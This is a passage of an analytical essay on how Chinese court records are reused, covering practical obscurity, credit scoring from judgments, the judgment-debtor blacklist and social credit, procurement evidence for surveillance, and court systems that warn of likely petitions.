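Much of a court record is public, since hearings are open and judgments appear online. In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument that compiling public facts harms no one.

The FBI kept "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing each person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the sheets of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the sheets after those three men had died, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists argued that he had almost no privacy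 left to protect, since every arrest and conviction was already on a public record somewhere. The appeals court agreed that his privacy interest was minimal at best.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse". It reasoned that the government would hardly have spent public money compiling and indexing the sheets if their contents had already been freely available. The court added that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate items do together, and that a computer preserves information people would otherwise have forgotten. The FBI kept a sheet until its subject turned 80. The court called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity", a term it borrowed from the government's side.

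The records of Wang's wage claim, his cousin's divorce and an old quarrel with a landlord are held in three different courthouses. A clerk could legally find them all, but collecting them would take more time than it is worth. The protection this gives Wang is called practical obscurity. A platform that gathers one person's cases from every court removes that protection without revealing anything secret.

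The ruling helps him less than the reasoning does. It concerned what the government must give to outsiders under the Freedom of Information Act. It kept Medico's sheet from reporters and neighbours, but the court did not object to the FBI holding such sheets or sharing them with police, banks and licensing bodies. In an earlier case that the opinion discusses, the court had also let New York keep a central computer file of everyone prescribed certain drugs. It acknowledged a threat to privacy but was satisfied with the state's safeguards against disclosure.

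Obscurity can also serve the government. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, stresses that the court let the FBI withhold records that were available elsewhere. Similarly, starting in 2021, Chinese courts took sensitive judgments off the public website. Journalists and researchers could no longer study them in bulk, but the judgments stayed in the courts' own databases, so the state kept its access.

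### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a test called contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), that does not depend on how hard a fact is to find. People share information in particular settings, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A new practice violates contextual integrity when it changes one of these in a way that the setting's norms do not allow.

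Wang gives the court his telephone number on the terms that the court and the other side will use it to conduct the case. If the court passes the number to the township's stability office, both the recipient and the terms change. On Nissenbaum's account, the transfer can be wrong even if the township already has his number from another source. Practical obscurity would give little reason to object in that case, because the township would already have the number.

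The appeal to norms is the weak point, because if Chinese courts have always been expected to help keep order, the transfer may already fit the norm. Nissenbaum argues that existing norms deserve only a presumption in their favour, and that the next question is whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. A court needs people to bring it their disputes and tell it the truth, and a transfer that frightens off witnesses in the next plasterer's case defeats that purpose.

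### Court judgments in a loan-default model

Lenders routinely reuse court records, mostly without controversy. *Evaluating the credit risk of SMEs using legal judgments*, a 2020 study by Chang Yin and three colleagues in the journal *Decision Support Systems*, added information from court judgments to a model of default among small and medium-sized firms, and this improved the model's predictions. Such firms often have sparse financial accounts, so a lender can learn something from repeated lawsuits by a firm's suppliers.

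A lender that wanted to do this would follow the same steps. It would extract each firm's role in the suit, the type of dispute, the sum and the result, match firms by name or registration code, and join the results to its own loan book. One feature might be the number of suits a firm lost in two years. The lender would already have the labels, because its accounts show which borrowers stopped paying.

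The lender's threshold also follows the rule given above, with money in place of a career. On a one-year loan of a million yuan at 8 percent, a lender that turns away a good borrower loses 80,000 yuan in interest. If a default loses 60 percent of the principal, lending to a bad borrower costs it 600,000. Leaving aside its own costs, the lender should refuse when the chance of default is above 80/680, or about 12 percent. Because the lender bears the consequences of both kinds of mistake, it has a reason to estimate that chance accurately, whereas the stability official bears the consequences of only one.

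All four answers change when lenders use court judgments. The purpose changes from settling a dispute to pricing a loan, and the reader from the parties and the curious public to a credit department that takes in thousands of judgments at once. The unit changes from the case to the firm, and the consequence is a refused or more expensive loan. Yet few people would call this function creep in Koops's sense, because the practice is old and borrowers know about it. Registry Trust keeps a public register of court judgments, most of them from England and Wales, that lenders routinely consult. Its *Q2 2026 Summary* (2026) counted 5,672,871 records on the register.

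Some versions of the model could still be unfair. A firm that sues its customers for unpaid bills can appear in as many judgments as a firm that never pays, so a poorly chosen feature such as "number of lawsuits" would penalize it for using the courts. Wang would face the same risk under any score that counted his cases without accounting for who had wronged whom.

Statistical tools built for other purposes can also be used for political prediction, since a logistic regression works the same way whatever the labels are. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who thinks that for a statistician targeted marketing and tracking terrorists are almost the same task. Andrejevic cites another writer's remark that the tools for judging credit risk and detecting fraud also serve homeland security, and concludes that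 function creep is almost irresistible. But political prediction also requires somebody to collect the political labels, choose a threshold and find an office that will act on the result. Each of these steps leaves traces, such as a budget line, a data request or a line in a tender.

### China's list of judgment debtors

The best-known reuse of Chinese court records, which involves no prediction, addresses a real problem that China Justice Observer and many others call "difficult enforcement": people win their cases and do not get paid. Guangming Online reported that Chinese courts took on 8.89 million new enforcement cases in the first nine months of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. They completed just under 40 percent and collected about half of the money.

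In October 2013 the Supreme People's Court opened an online list of people who refuse to comply with judgments. According to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), the list shows the names and partly masked identity numbers of individuals and company representatives, who may not buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (China Daily, 2018) reports that they are also banned from serving as company executives or legal representatives. If Wang's firm went on the list, its owner could not fly or take high-speed trains.

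Courts had placed more than 14.5 million people on the list by July 2019, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). That total is cumulative, and many of those people have since come off the list. In 2025 the courts added 2.34 million entries and removed 2.67 million, according to figures the Supreme People's Court gave Huanqiu and other media in March 2026. The work report gives a 5.2 percent fall in the number of people listed that year. If the net removal of 330,000 entries accounts for that fall, the list held about six million at the end of 2025. This estimate supports only a rough figure of several million, because the 5.2 percent refers to people and the 330,000 to entries, and one debtor can have several entries.

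The list began to shrink in 2024, for the first time in a decade. Shao Changmao, a deputy head of the court's enforcement department, called this a positive sign that the measures and the social credit system were having an effect. But the courts have also changed whom they list. They no longer list debtors who really have nothing to seize, and they give a grace period to some who are willing to pay. The change was overdue, because a travel ban cannot make people pay money they don't have. The shorter list may reflect this narrower definition of dishonesty as much as better behaviour.

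Of the steps in the chain, the list uses extraction, matching, joining and an alert, but no learned label or probability. A judge decides that a particular person has refused to obey a particular judgment. The court and the transport companies then match identity card and passport details, and the booking fails. By July 2019 this had stopped about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets and nearly 6 million of train tickets. The Chinese state can therefore already apply a court's decision about a named person automatically and nationwide, at counters run by other organisations. Anyone who wanted to act on a political score would already have a way to enforce it.

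By 2019, the court had agreements with 60 government entities to punish people on the list jointly, according to China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt*. More than ten agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, the central bank and the civil aviation authority, now also give courts information to help them find debtors and their assets. A unified platform set up in 2025 strengthened the search.

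One of the court's showcase prosecutions was of a debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, who took 25 trips abroad while under a spending ban. He got round the freeze on his bank account by linking his parents-in-law's cards to his WeChat account. The case suggests that the search will extend to relatives next. To catch debtors who do the same, a court needs to know who their relatives are. This is a legitimate reason to connect court files to family records, but the connection would be just as useful to an official looking for a relative who could put pressure on a petitioner.

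### The debtor list and social credit

The social credit system is closer to a loose collection of blacklists, company ratings and local schemes than to the single score for every citizen that foreign accounts often describe. A 2026 study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, found that agencies and localities run separate systems and that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour, IANS reports. The debtor list is one of the system's main parts, and the Supreme People's Court says that the list contributes to the whole, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025).

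Court data also enter the system more generally, through the national catalogue of public credit information. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reports that one of the catalogue's thirteen categories covers judgments and their enforcement. A companion list sets out fourteen penalties for dishonesty. Such lists limit what officials may collect and how they may punish, but they also make court outcomes a standard part of a system with much wider aims than collecting debts. Shao called trustworthiness "a key element of social governance".

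At first, the debtor list hardly changed the purpose of the court record. The travel ban exists to make the debtor pay the judgment, which is what enforcement was always for. But the record's readers, once the parties and the enforcement judge, are now the general public and dozens of agencies. The record also now applies to the person rather than only to the debt, since the ban follows debtors into dealings that have nothing to do with what they owe. The consequence has grown from losing assets to losing freedoms. With the move into social credit, the purpose starts to change from collecting one debt to rating a person's general trustworthiness. Lin warns that ratings built on large stores of personal data could turn from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour.

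There is still a strong case for the list. Failing to enforce a judgment wrongs the person who won it, and for a plasterer owed 30,000 yuan, a public list may be the only way to put pressure on an owner who has hidden his money. The Supreme People's Court says 18.85 million debtors have paid because of the list since it began. That figure is surely too high, because there is no comparison group and some of those debtors might have paid anyway, after their accounts were frozen or out of conscience. But even a fraction of it would mean that millions of people got what a court said they were owed.

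The danger is that the same mechanism can list an owner who cheats his workers and a blogger who loses a defamation suit brought by an official and will not pay. A politically convenient judgment would be enough to keep the blogger off planes, with no change to the system, and the court's enforcement department could carry it out in good faith.

Debtors at least know that they are on the list and why, and they can get off it by paying. Under the general rules on credit repair, 信用修复管理办法 (2026), the national credit platform must stop sharing a repaired record with regulators, local governments and private credit firms. But a commentary in Economic Daily in October 2026 explained that repair only changes the record's status from "dishonest, unrepaired" to "dishonest, repaired" and never deletes the historical fact. A program could use either status as an input.

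If an office scored Wang for petition risk, nobody would have to tell him, and he could not clear the score by paying a debt, as a listed debtor can. A public list of debtors has to be visible because it works partly through shame, while a warning about a possible petitioner works best if he never hears of it.

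## What patents, tenders and official reports can prove

An office that scored Wang Jun for petition risk would not make the score public. Outsiders have to infer how courts and police use his file from documents that officials and companies publish for other reasons, such as finding a supplier or winning a customer.

A deployment is documented when the evidence identifies the system, the office running it, the real cases or people it covers, and a period when staff were using it. A court that buys petition-warning software but never turns it on has not deployed it. Few claims about Chinese surveillance meet this standard, usually because of the type of document they rely on.

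### A ladder of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What leaders want | Whether anyone has a plan or a budget |
| Patent | Someone has designed a method | Whether anyone has built it |
| Tender | An office wanted a system and set a budget | Whether it got one |
| Contract award | The office hired a named company | Whether the product arrived or worked |
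| Acceptance or maintenance notice | The buyer took delivery or still pays for upkeep | Who uses it, and for what |
| Official report of use | Officials vouch for it, often with an example | The failures they leave out |
| Independent observation | An outsider saw people using it | Whether that office is typical |
| Leaked data | What the system recorded about real people | Whether the data are genuine and complete |

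This ranking by strength is only approximate. A maintenance contract can be better evidence that software is in use than an official report saying so, because offices seldom keep paying for software nobody uses, while a press office can praise unused software without consequence.

Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, wrote in *论数字法院* (2024) that digital courts would provide constant quality checks and "risk warning" inside the courts and play a part in social governance outside them. The system his court later tried to buy mostly warns judges about their own mistakes, but a reader looking for political surveillance could misread "risk warning" as warnings about litigants.

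Patents mislead because their detail can make a system look as if it exists. An applicant has to explain a method well enough for a specialist to follow it, but doesn't have to build anything, and may only want to block a rival or impress customers. The patent for a court system that warns of likely petitions and the policing patents of 2025 and 2026 prove only that someone designed such systems. Product pages have a similar weakness. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* (2023) relies partly on an archived page from the camera maker Dahua, which launched its banner alarm in 2021 and still offered it in May 2023. That is good evidence that the alarm was on sale, but not that any police force bought it or turned it on.

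A signed contract can prove that police bought a system while revealing very little about what it does. In August 2024 the police of Luoyang, in Henan province, hired Taiji Computer to build a platform (洛阳市公安局, 2024). In the published contract, the code "#A0001#" replaces the key word in the platform's name, and codes also replace most of its functions. "Statistical analysis", "performance evaluation" and some office equipment are still legible.

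Acceptance is the check that a product works, and the buyer usually carries it out. In 2026, the police in Shanghai's Huangpu district planned to run the acceptance check themselves for a 4.127 million yuan analysis platform. They would pay half the price after approving the main work and the rest after final acceptance and an audit. The officials who asked for the platform would have to explain the waste if it failed, so they have a reason to pass it.

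The background sections of tenders for upgrades contain some of the best evidence that a system is in use. In a 2026 tender for improvements, Shanghai's petition office explained that its existing system had been running since 2018 and listed what it wanted to add, including modules for screening disputes and maintaining order, and an interface for third-party data. The tender therefore proves that petition staff use the existing system, but not that they have received the additions.

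Official reports on the use of surveillance systems tend to be success stories. The New York Times found one in state media about a man in northern China who kept entering a residential compound with different companions. An automated alert led police to investigate, and they discovered that he belonged to a pyramid scheme. If the account is true, the system produced an alert and officers acted on it. The account does not include the number of false alerts.

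Independent observers rarely see these systems in use. Liu and Li did so with Shenzhen's drafting software, which judges have no reason to hide, but political policing is much harder to observe. In February 2020 police caught Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights advocate who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had not used a mobile phone, though he had gone out for exercise and meals. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, that proving surveillance systems led to someone's capture is "like trying to find a needle in the sea". An authenticated leaked table with a name, a score and a date would prove it in a particular case.

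### How researchers study tenders

Most systematic evidence comes from procurement records. According to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), Chinese law requires agencies to keep records of bids and make them public, but the notices are scattered across hard-to-search pages and often disappear quickly. Researchers have to copy them in bulk while they are still online.

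ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, remains the model for this work. They made one list of keywords for surveillance, such as "facial recognition camera", and another for buyers, such as police forces, political-legal committees and petition offices. They counted a notice on the central government's procurement site only if it matched the first list and its purchaser-name field matched the second. This produced 76,375 notices, dated June 2004 to May 2020. ChinaFile then used programs to extract places and prices, and made a subset of 22,061 notices that announced a winning bidder.

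Authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. They spent more than 14 billion yuan through procurement notices from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes, a national programme to cover public places with cameras. The award notices listed more than 8,500 offices as purchasers, and about a tenth of them were Party bodies. The phrase "human face" appeared in one award notice in 2009 and in about 470 in 2019.

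These figures count published notices, which may not match the number of purchases. One purchase can appear as an announcement, a correction and an award, so the 22,061 awards among 76,375 notices don't show that most tenders failed. Keyword searches also return irrelevant documents. *Ping'an*, part of the name of the Safe Cities programme, means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names, so ChinaFile replaced it with narrower terms for its budget case studies. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports a rise of nearly 1,900 percent in surveillance notices from 2010 to 2019, but some of that growth may come from offices starting to put their notices online.

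Deletion is a worse problem because it is not random. Only 176 of the notices, about 0.2 percent, came from Xinjiang, which has nearly 2 percent of China's population. They date from years when the state was building its most intense surveillance there. ChinaFile thinks officials probably removed some notices after journalists wrote about them. A count of the surviving notices would greatly understate surveillance in Xinjiang.

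About 7,000 of the notices had attachments, and only several hundred explained at length why an office wanted the equipment, so ChinaFile's account of what officials think depends on the more detailed ones. ChinaFile also left out agencies whose main job is not surveillance, and its list of buyers does not mention courts. Its totals therefore cannot show whether courts bought less surveillance technology than the police or fell outside the search.

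Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a newer version of the method for *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related requests among more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The model translated these, and the researchers read a large share themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which they took as a sign that the military was experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

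Probasco and colleagues did not count the military's requests by type because many cover several tasks or give too little detail. That makes their study less quotable than ChinaFile's but avoids some false precision. They quote the requests without citing individual documents because the requests are no longer online and the subject is sensitive, so other researchers must ask for the sources to check the quotations. They state that a request cannot show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether soldiers adopted it.

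The Chinese military openly asked for software that would predict social unrest from news, social media and business data. This finding is relevant to courts only because it suggests that Chinese agencies are willing, at least sometimes, to put such requests in public documents.

### Crowd alarms in Zhangjiang

A 2023 tender for an AI platform in Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, called for alarms when crowds gathered but did not specify the threshold for triggering them.

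A camera program can estimate how many people are in view, but someone has to decide what counts as a gathering. The rule needs at least a number of people, an area and a length of time. If the rule were ten people standing within 100 square metres for five minutes, Wang Jun and his eleven workmates would trigger it by waiting at the firm's gate for their wages, and so would a bus queue or a dance class in the park. If the number were 300, the plasterers would not trigger it, but a dangerous crush outside a station would.

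The rule missing from the tender would have been the best clue to the purpose. A limit in people per square metre would suggest crowd safety, whereas a low limit on the number of people outside a government building would suggest monitoring for protests. Without the rule, the tender fits both purposes equally well, and the officials may not have decided between them. The settings can also change after delivery without a new contract. In July 2019, for example, the political-legal committee of Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a face-recognition system that could hold up to 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold. The purchase shows how many lists the system could hold, but not who is on them.

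The buyer's identity is limited evidence of how software will be used. The urban operations centre of Yangpu, another Shanghai district, set a deadline of 10 August 2026 for bids to supply software that analyses crowds at important sites, with a budget of 4.38 million yuan. The centre may want the software for ordinary reasons, such as preventing crushes at holiday events. But it also works alongside the police, so the software could later be used for other purposes even if its first use is benign.

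The town government's own files probably contain better evidence on Zhangjiang. In 2023 it set up a task force under the mayor to run its digital projects, whose members included an outside company. The task force was to meet every two weeks, with a separate monthly meeting on how departments were building and using each application. Minutes of those meetings might record who chose the alarm settings and what happened when an alarm went off.

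### Petition warnings in court tenders

A search found no published tender in which a Chinese court or political-legal committee asked for a forecast of which cases would lead to petitions or protests. Such a request would be the most direct evidence that courts buy political risk prediction. The closest court request, in Shanghai's case-handling tender, is for a warning when a party has petitioned before. The warning would tell the judge about Wang's past petitions, and the judge might well draw conclusions from them, but the software would not calculate a risk.

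A second Shanghai tender, 上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求, is for a case supervision system due to be completed by the end of 2026. It is the natural place to look for petition forecasts, because the court wanted to start preventing errors instead of correcting them afterwards. The tender lists 283 models, each a rule or program that looks for one type of problem. Most of them, 244, check the court's own work. They warn a judge who has, for example, cited a repealed law, failed to refund a court fee, left a defence lawyer's opinion out of a judgment or scheduled a criminal hearing too soon.

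One of these comes close to a petition warning, since it flags people who repeatedly phone the court's hotline or submit online complaints, and who could plausibly go on to petition. The court's stated aim was to respond better so that people would not need to call again. In a related tender, the Shanghai courts wanted to route repeat callers to the staff member they had spoken to before. This is good service, but it also produces a list of dissatisfied litigants that another office could find useful.

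The remaining 39 models come under "social governance". Nineteen would analyse types of dispute to produce advice for policymakers. One of these would examine why Shanghai residents sue so often, and another would examine the disputes that have followed the transfer of powers over illegal buildings to subdistrict offices. A third would help keep the city's fund for unpaid wages working when employers go bankrupt, which could get Wang his money. The other twenty share court data with other bodies, including data on named people such as victims of domestic violence, offenders serving sentences in the community, and litigants whom the welfare department might help.

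Under the design, a language model extracts details from the case, a judge confirms the uncertain ones, and the system copies the details to the city's big data centre. Each listed purpose is easy to defend, but the court would also have a permanent channel for sending personal details out of case files. Adding a new type of data would be far easier than building the channel. The court also wanted statistics on how many alerts each model sent and how many of them judges found helpful. If Shanghai published those figures, outsiders would have much better evidence of use than the tender provides.

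The document also shows how keyword searches can produce false matches. It contains "petition office" and several instances of "risk warning", so a program looking for both would mark it as describing a petition-warning system. But the petition office appears only in the section on the court's canteen, as one of several sources of canteen income.

Other offices do ask for something closer to political warning. The Shanghai police (上海市公安局) wanted a petition-handling system that would quickly spot key problems and flag hidden dangers to society. The city's complaints hotline (上海12345热线) wanted to detect social trends and issue "intelligent" risk warnings so that officials could act before people complained. In 2019 the Beijing High People's Court tried to buy public-opinion monitoring, according to ChinaFile's *Beijing High People’s Court Public Opinion Monitoring Data Processing Program*.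 ChinaFile's *Message Control*, a study of some 3,100 notices for such services, describes the services as tools for tracking, steering or erasing online speech. The Beijing notice therefore shows that the court wanted to monitor the public through online posts rather than case files.

The lack of a court tender for such systems is some evidence that courts have not made large, purpose-built purchases, since Shanghai's courts publish their requirements in great detail and the military asks openly for unrest forecasts. It is much weaker evidence against smaller projects, because a court could write the software itself, use a language model it already has, or send data to a police system that appears in another agency's tender. Officials could also hide the request behind codes, as Luoyang's police did, or take it offline.

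### Why officials and vendors exaggerate

Vendors exaggerate to win contracts. In *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, Vivian Wang (2025) reported from a Beijing conference where technology companies pitched to police officers from across the country. One chief executive suggested his software could help police understand a person's habits, connections and even state of mind from medical history, online shopping and smart home appliances. Wang could not tell how many of the systems worked. The customers would often have struggled to tell too, because a police chief can check whether a camera recognises a face but would need years of careful records to check whether software predicts trouble.

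Officials also have reasons to overstate their results. When the central government announces a campaign, local offices need to show that they have joined it. The 2015 video surveillance policy aimed for complete coverage of key public areas by 2020, which gave officials little reason to report a shortfall. The national push to use AI everywhere has created similar pressure. Gu Jianguo, a former senior official at the Ministry of Public Security, told the conference that the security industry was among the most successful in applying AI and added, "We don't need to be modest." Officials make large claims for small projects too. Jiangpu Road subdistrict in Shanghai set aside two million yuan in 2025 for a platform combining mediation, legal services and public-order control, and said it aimed to create a centre that would lead the country.

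ChinaFile accepts that procurement notices are wish lists, but argues that they still give an excellent view of the government's intent. In 2017, police in a district of Harbin, a city in north-east China, asked for a module that would learn from old terrorism and violence cases and make predictions about everyone. The request shows what the police wanted, even if the software was useless. Vendors' exaggerated claims are also evidence of demand, because companies try to guess what their customers will pay for. At the Beijing conference, they advertised their ability to target migrant workers and people who complain to the government.

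Tenders are weaker evidence of what officials want when nobody knows who wrote them. Companies act as middlemen in Chinese government procurement and prepare many of the long attachments. Two counties in Gansu used identical language to request daily risk scores for everyone on camera, and several documents elsewhere share the same passage about people banding together across jurisdictions to stir up trouble. This repetition suggests that the documents were written from templates. A county that pays for a system described in template language has accepted its aims, at least on paper, but the copied passages are not independent evidence of what officials want.

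Another reply is that the claims don't need to be true. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Vivian Wang that surveillance can work without being very accurate, because people who believe they are being watched behave more cautiously. This is persuasive for cameras and police robots, which everyone can see, but a secret score attached to a lawsuit cannot frighten a worker who has never heard of it. If rumours of such scores spread, though, his workmates might decide not to sue.

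## Court systems that warn of cases likely to cause petitions or protest

The Supreme People's Court has told Chinese courts to develop something close to software that forecasts petitions, though they may not advertise for it. Its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set out the uses of AI that courts across the country should support. Article 11 lists "early warning of social governance risk" alongside mediation advice and predictions about lawsuits.

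Social governance ranges from settling disputes to containing unrest, so the phrase could cover telling the housing bureau that dozens of buyers are suing the same developer or warning that Wang Jun may go to Beijing to petition over his unpaid wages. The opinions leave courts to decide which kind of warning to issue and who should receive it.

### Limits in the 2022 opinions

Under Article 5, AI may never make a decision in the judge's place, however far the technology advances. Its results are for reference only, both in deciding cases and in supervising judges, and users may refuse its help. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

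This protects Wang from a judgment that no judge has thought about, but it does little to protect him from a warning, which leaves the decision to a person. A court leader could read that Wang's claim is risky and press the judge to settle it quietly without anyone letting a machine decide the case.

The articles on data offer him little more. Article 19 requires courts to develop systems that share judicial data between departments and levels of government. Article 20 requires them to grade data by sensitivity, protect sensitive information and hold ethics and security reviews. These rules should help protect Wang's file from theft and careless handling, but they don't restrict what an authorised office may do with it. Some sharing was already under way when the opinions came out. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported in 2022 that the smart court system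 could reach police, prosecutor and government databases. That report describes courts getting data from other agencies, not sending them warnings.

Article 6 requires transparency, which means courts must let "relevant authoritative entities" examine their AI systems and must explain the systems' abilities and limits to users. The user of a warning screen is a judge or court leader, so Wang might never learn that his case had set off an alert. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) argues that terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" give a false impression that Chinese and common-law courts agree about AI. For example, a British lawyer who read "transparency" in Article 6 would probably expect it to include telling the person affected.

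The opinions are judicial policy rather than statute, and the Blavatnik School of Government found no Chinese legislation specifically on AI in the justice system.

### Why a court would want an early warning

In February 2019 the Shandong High People's Court had 1,241 cases in which litigants had taken their complaints to the provincial authorities or to Beijing. It divided the cases among the province's three levels of courts and made a named court leader responsible for each case. The leader was to work with a division head, a staff member and a contact from the petition office. The court wanted all of these petitioners to stop petitioning by the end of the year.

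The notice also told courts to hold down the number of new cases and to judge success by an official formula on petitions, "three in place and one handled". Under it, officials should solve the problem if the petitioner's demand is reasonable, persuade the petitioner if it is not, help those in hardship, and deal with illegal behaviour under the law. Wang, who is owed money under a court judgment, should fall under the first rule, but the police could apply the last if he stood outside a ministry with a banner.

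A warning at an earlier stage could save much of this work. It could also help a court carry out any part of the formula, so a warning system's purpose is hard to tell from its name.

### A patent for predicting complaints about courts

Chinese patent application CN111260223A, which Patsnap lists in English as *Judgment risk intelligent identification and early warning method and system*, describes a system for predicting which lawsuits will cause trouble for a court. It is only a design, but it covers every step from the first complaint to the alert.

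The system's web crawler collects news, blog posts and comments about the court, and the court adds its own records of petitions. Software then searches the court's database for the case behind each complaint. Suppose a bricklayer, posting under a nickname, writes that the court took eight months to tell him his boss was bankrupt. The trade, the delay and the bankruptcy may be enough for the court to find his file and identify him before the system makes any prediction.

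People then label these cases by hand according to the kind of risk they carried, and the developers train a model on them. The system's quality depends on these labels. The 2024 article *中国司法治理下涉诉信访基本理论与实践出路* traces court-related petitions to failings in the courts, the litigants themselves, the legal system, traditional culture, and economic and social change. A case that ended in a petition may therefore have had a careless judge, a stubborn claimant or a debtor with no money. If the labellers put all three under "petition risk", the model will learn which cases attract complaints but not which ones the court got wrong. The patent's model can predict several categories of risk, so a court could separate them.

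The model scores each new case after filing, when the court's business system passes it on. By then the software has data on the parties and the subject of the dispute, but the court has not yet had a chance to mishandle the case. With the invented weights used earlier, Wang's chance of petitioning would be about 5 percent at filing and 20 percent after enforcement failed, and most of that increase comes from an event that happens after the case is scored. A score at filing may identify contentious people and subjects well, but it cannot identify cases that the court later mishandles.

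Next the system combines the predicted risks into an index, which it converts into a warning level. A simple method would be to multiply the chance of each kind of trouble by a weight for its seriousness and add the results. Suppose the model gives Wang's claim a 5 percent chance of a petition, a 10 percent chance of a hostile post and a 2 percent chance of a crowd at the courthouse, and the court weights these at 10, 3 and 50. The index is 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.8. If amber starts at 1 and red at 3, his case is amber. Before an important Party meeting the court might raise the weight for crowds to 120, which would raise the index to 3.2 and turn the case red, although nothing in Wang's file had changed.

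The warning level determines who receives the alert and how it appears on the screen. Court staff then give feedback on the warning, which developers use to adjust the model. This feedback is hard to interpret because a warning can prevent the petition it predicts. For example, a red alert might lead the court to find emergency money for Wang, who then goes home satisfied. If a clerk marks the alert as false because no petition followed, the model will learn to stop warning about people like him, but if the clerk marks it as correct, the model will count a petition that never happened. The court could find out how often its red alerts are right only by leaving some red cases alone, which no court leader with a petition target would want to do.

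### Yibin's alerts to court leaders

The courts of Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, have described a working system with the more modest aim of picking out cases that court leaders should supervise.

Before the reforms of the mid-2010s, a Chinese court leader could sign off on a judge's draft without having heard the case. A 2015 opinion from the Supreme People's Court ended that power but still required court leaders to supervise what officials call the "four types of cases". These are group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a significant impact on society, cases that may conflict with earlier decisions, and cases in which someone has reported the judge for misconduct. Only part of this list concerns unrest, and supervising the last two types would make sense in any court system.

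*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains how the reform led judges to resist supervision in the name of independence and made leaders worry that any supervision would look like illegal interference. Yibin's intermediate court responded with written rules in 2017 and 2018 and then with software. It drew up separate lists of items for criminal, civil and administrative cases. The software extracts data from each incoming case and runs it through a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to see whether the case belongs to one of the four types.

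Yibin's 2018 rules give examples of cases likely to cause petitions or protest, including those with a large number of litigants over an issue such as labour and those in which a government department of the same rank as the court is a party. Wang's claim might match the first example if the court counts twelve plasterers as a large number. Each court can set its own level of sensitivity, so the same claim could be flagged in one district but not in another.

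When the software flags a case, a court leader has to respond. The platform records why the case was flagged, what the leader decided and why, and what happened afterwards, as well as any failure to reply. For some cases it alerts the next higher court, which can take over supervision or leave it to the lower court. If a judge misses a required step, the platform can freeze the case until a leader releases it.

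Yibin's rules give leaders a fixed set of options. They can follow the case's progress, read the file, sit in on the hearing, send the judge similar judgments, ask for a report or, when necessary, replace the judge. They may not change the ruling themselves or give oral instructions. A leader who disagrees with the judge has to take the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee, a panel of its senior members.

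Papagianneas argues that this gives the party-state a controlled way to intervene in sensitive cases while leaving ordinary ones to the law. It has some advantages for judges, because instructions on the platform are recorded, unlike informal spoken ones, and a leader who wants to help a friend's company has to give a reason in writing. But leaders still have influence over judges' careers and can still telephone them. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidance on the four types, leaders can also supervise other cases where they think it necessary, so the list doesn't set a firm limit.

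### Jiangxi and Hebei

The Jiangxi High People's Court automated the same job because its filing clerks, who were supposed to notice and report sensitive cases, did so haphazardly, and court leaders learned of some too late. The court's "Trial e-Management" platform now screens the digital file of each new case, compares it with others in the database, identifies its type and produces a risk assessment. "Risk" here could mean anything from a late judgment to a protest. If the case is one of the four types, the platform sends it directly to a court leader, who has to choose a measure on screen.

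The same platform tracks cases that have dragged on too long and checks 41 points in the judicial process where corruption or procedural error might occur. These functions could help Wang, since delays are a common reason people get angry with courts.

Jiangxi introduced the platform in every court in the province. Officials acknowledged in their own report that some local courts made little use of it. They had no reason to invent this, so it is better evidence than praise would be. Papagianneas relied on reports of this kind for both platforms, and makes no claim about how judges and leaders respond to alerts. He names six other courts that designed platforms to improve supervision, including Zhejiang's high court and several in Beijing.

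*Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021) compares Yibin's platform with an assistant that Jiangxi's courts designed to lighten judges' workload. Although the two projects had nearly opposite aims, both increased supervisors' control over judges and reduced judges' discretion.

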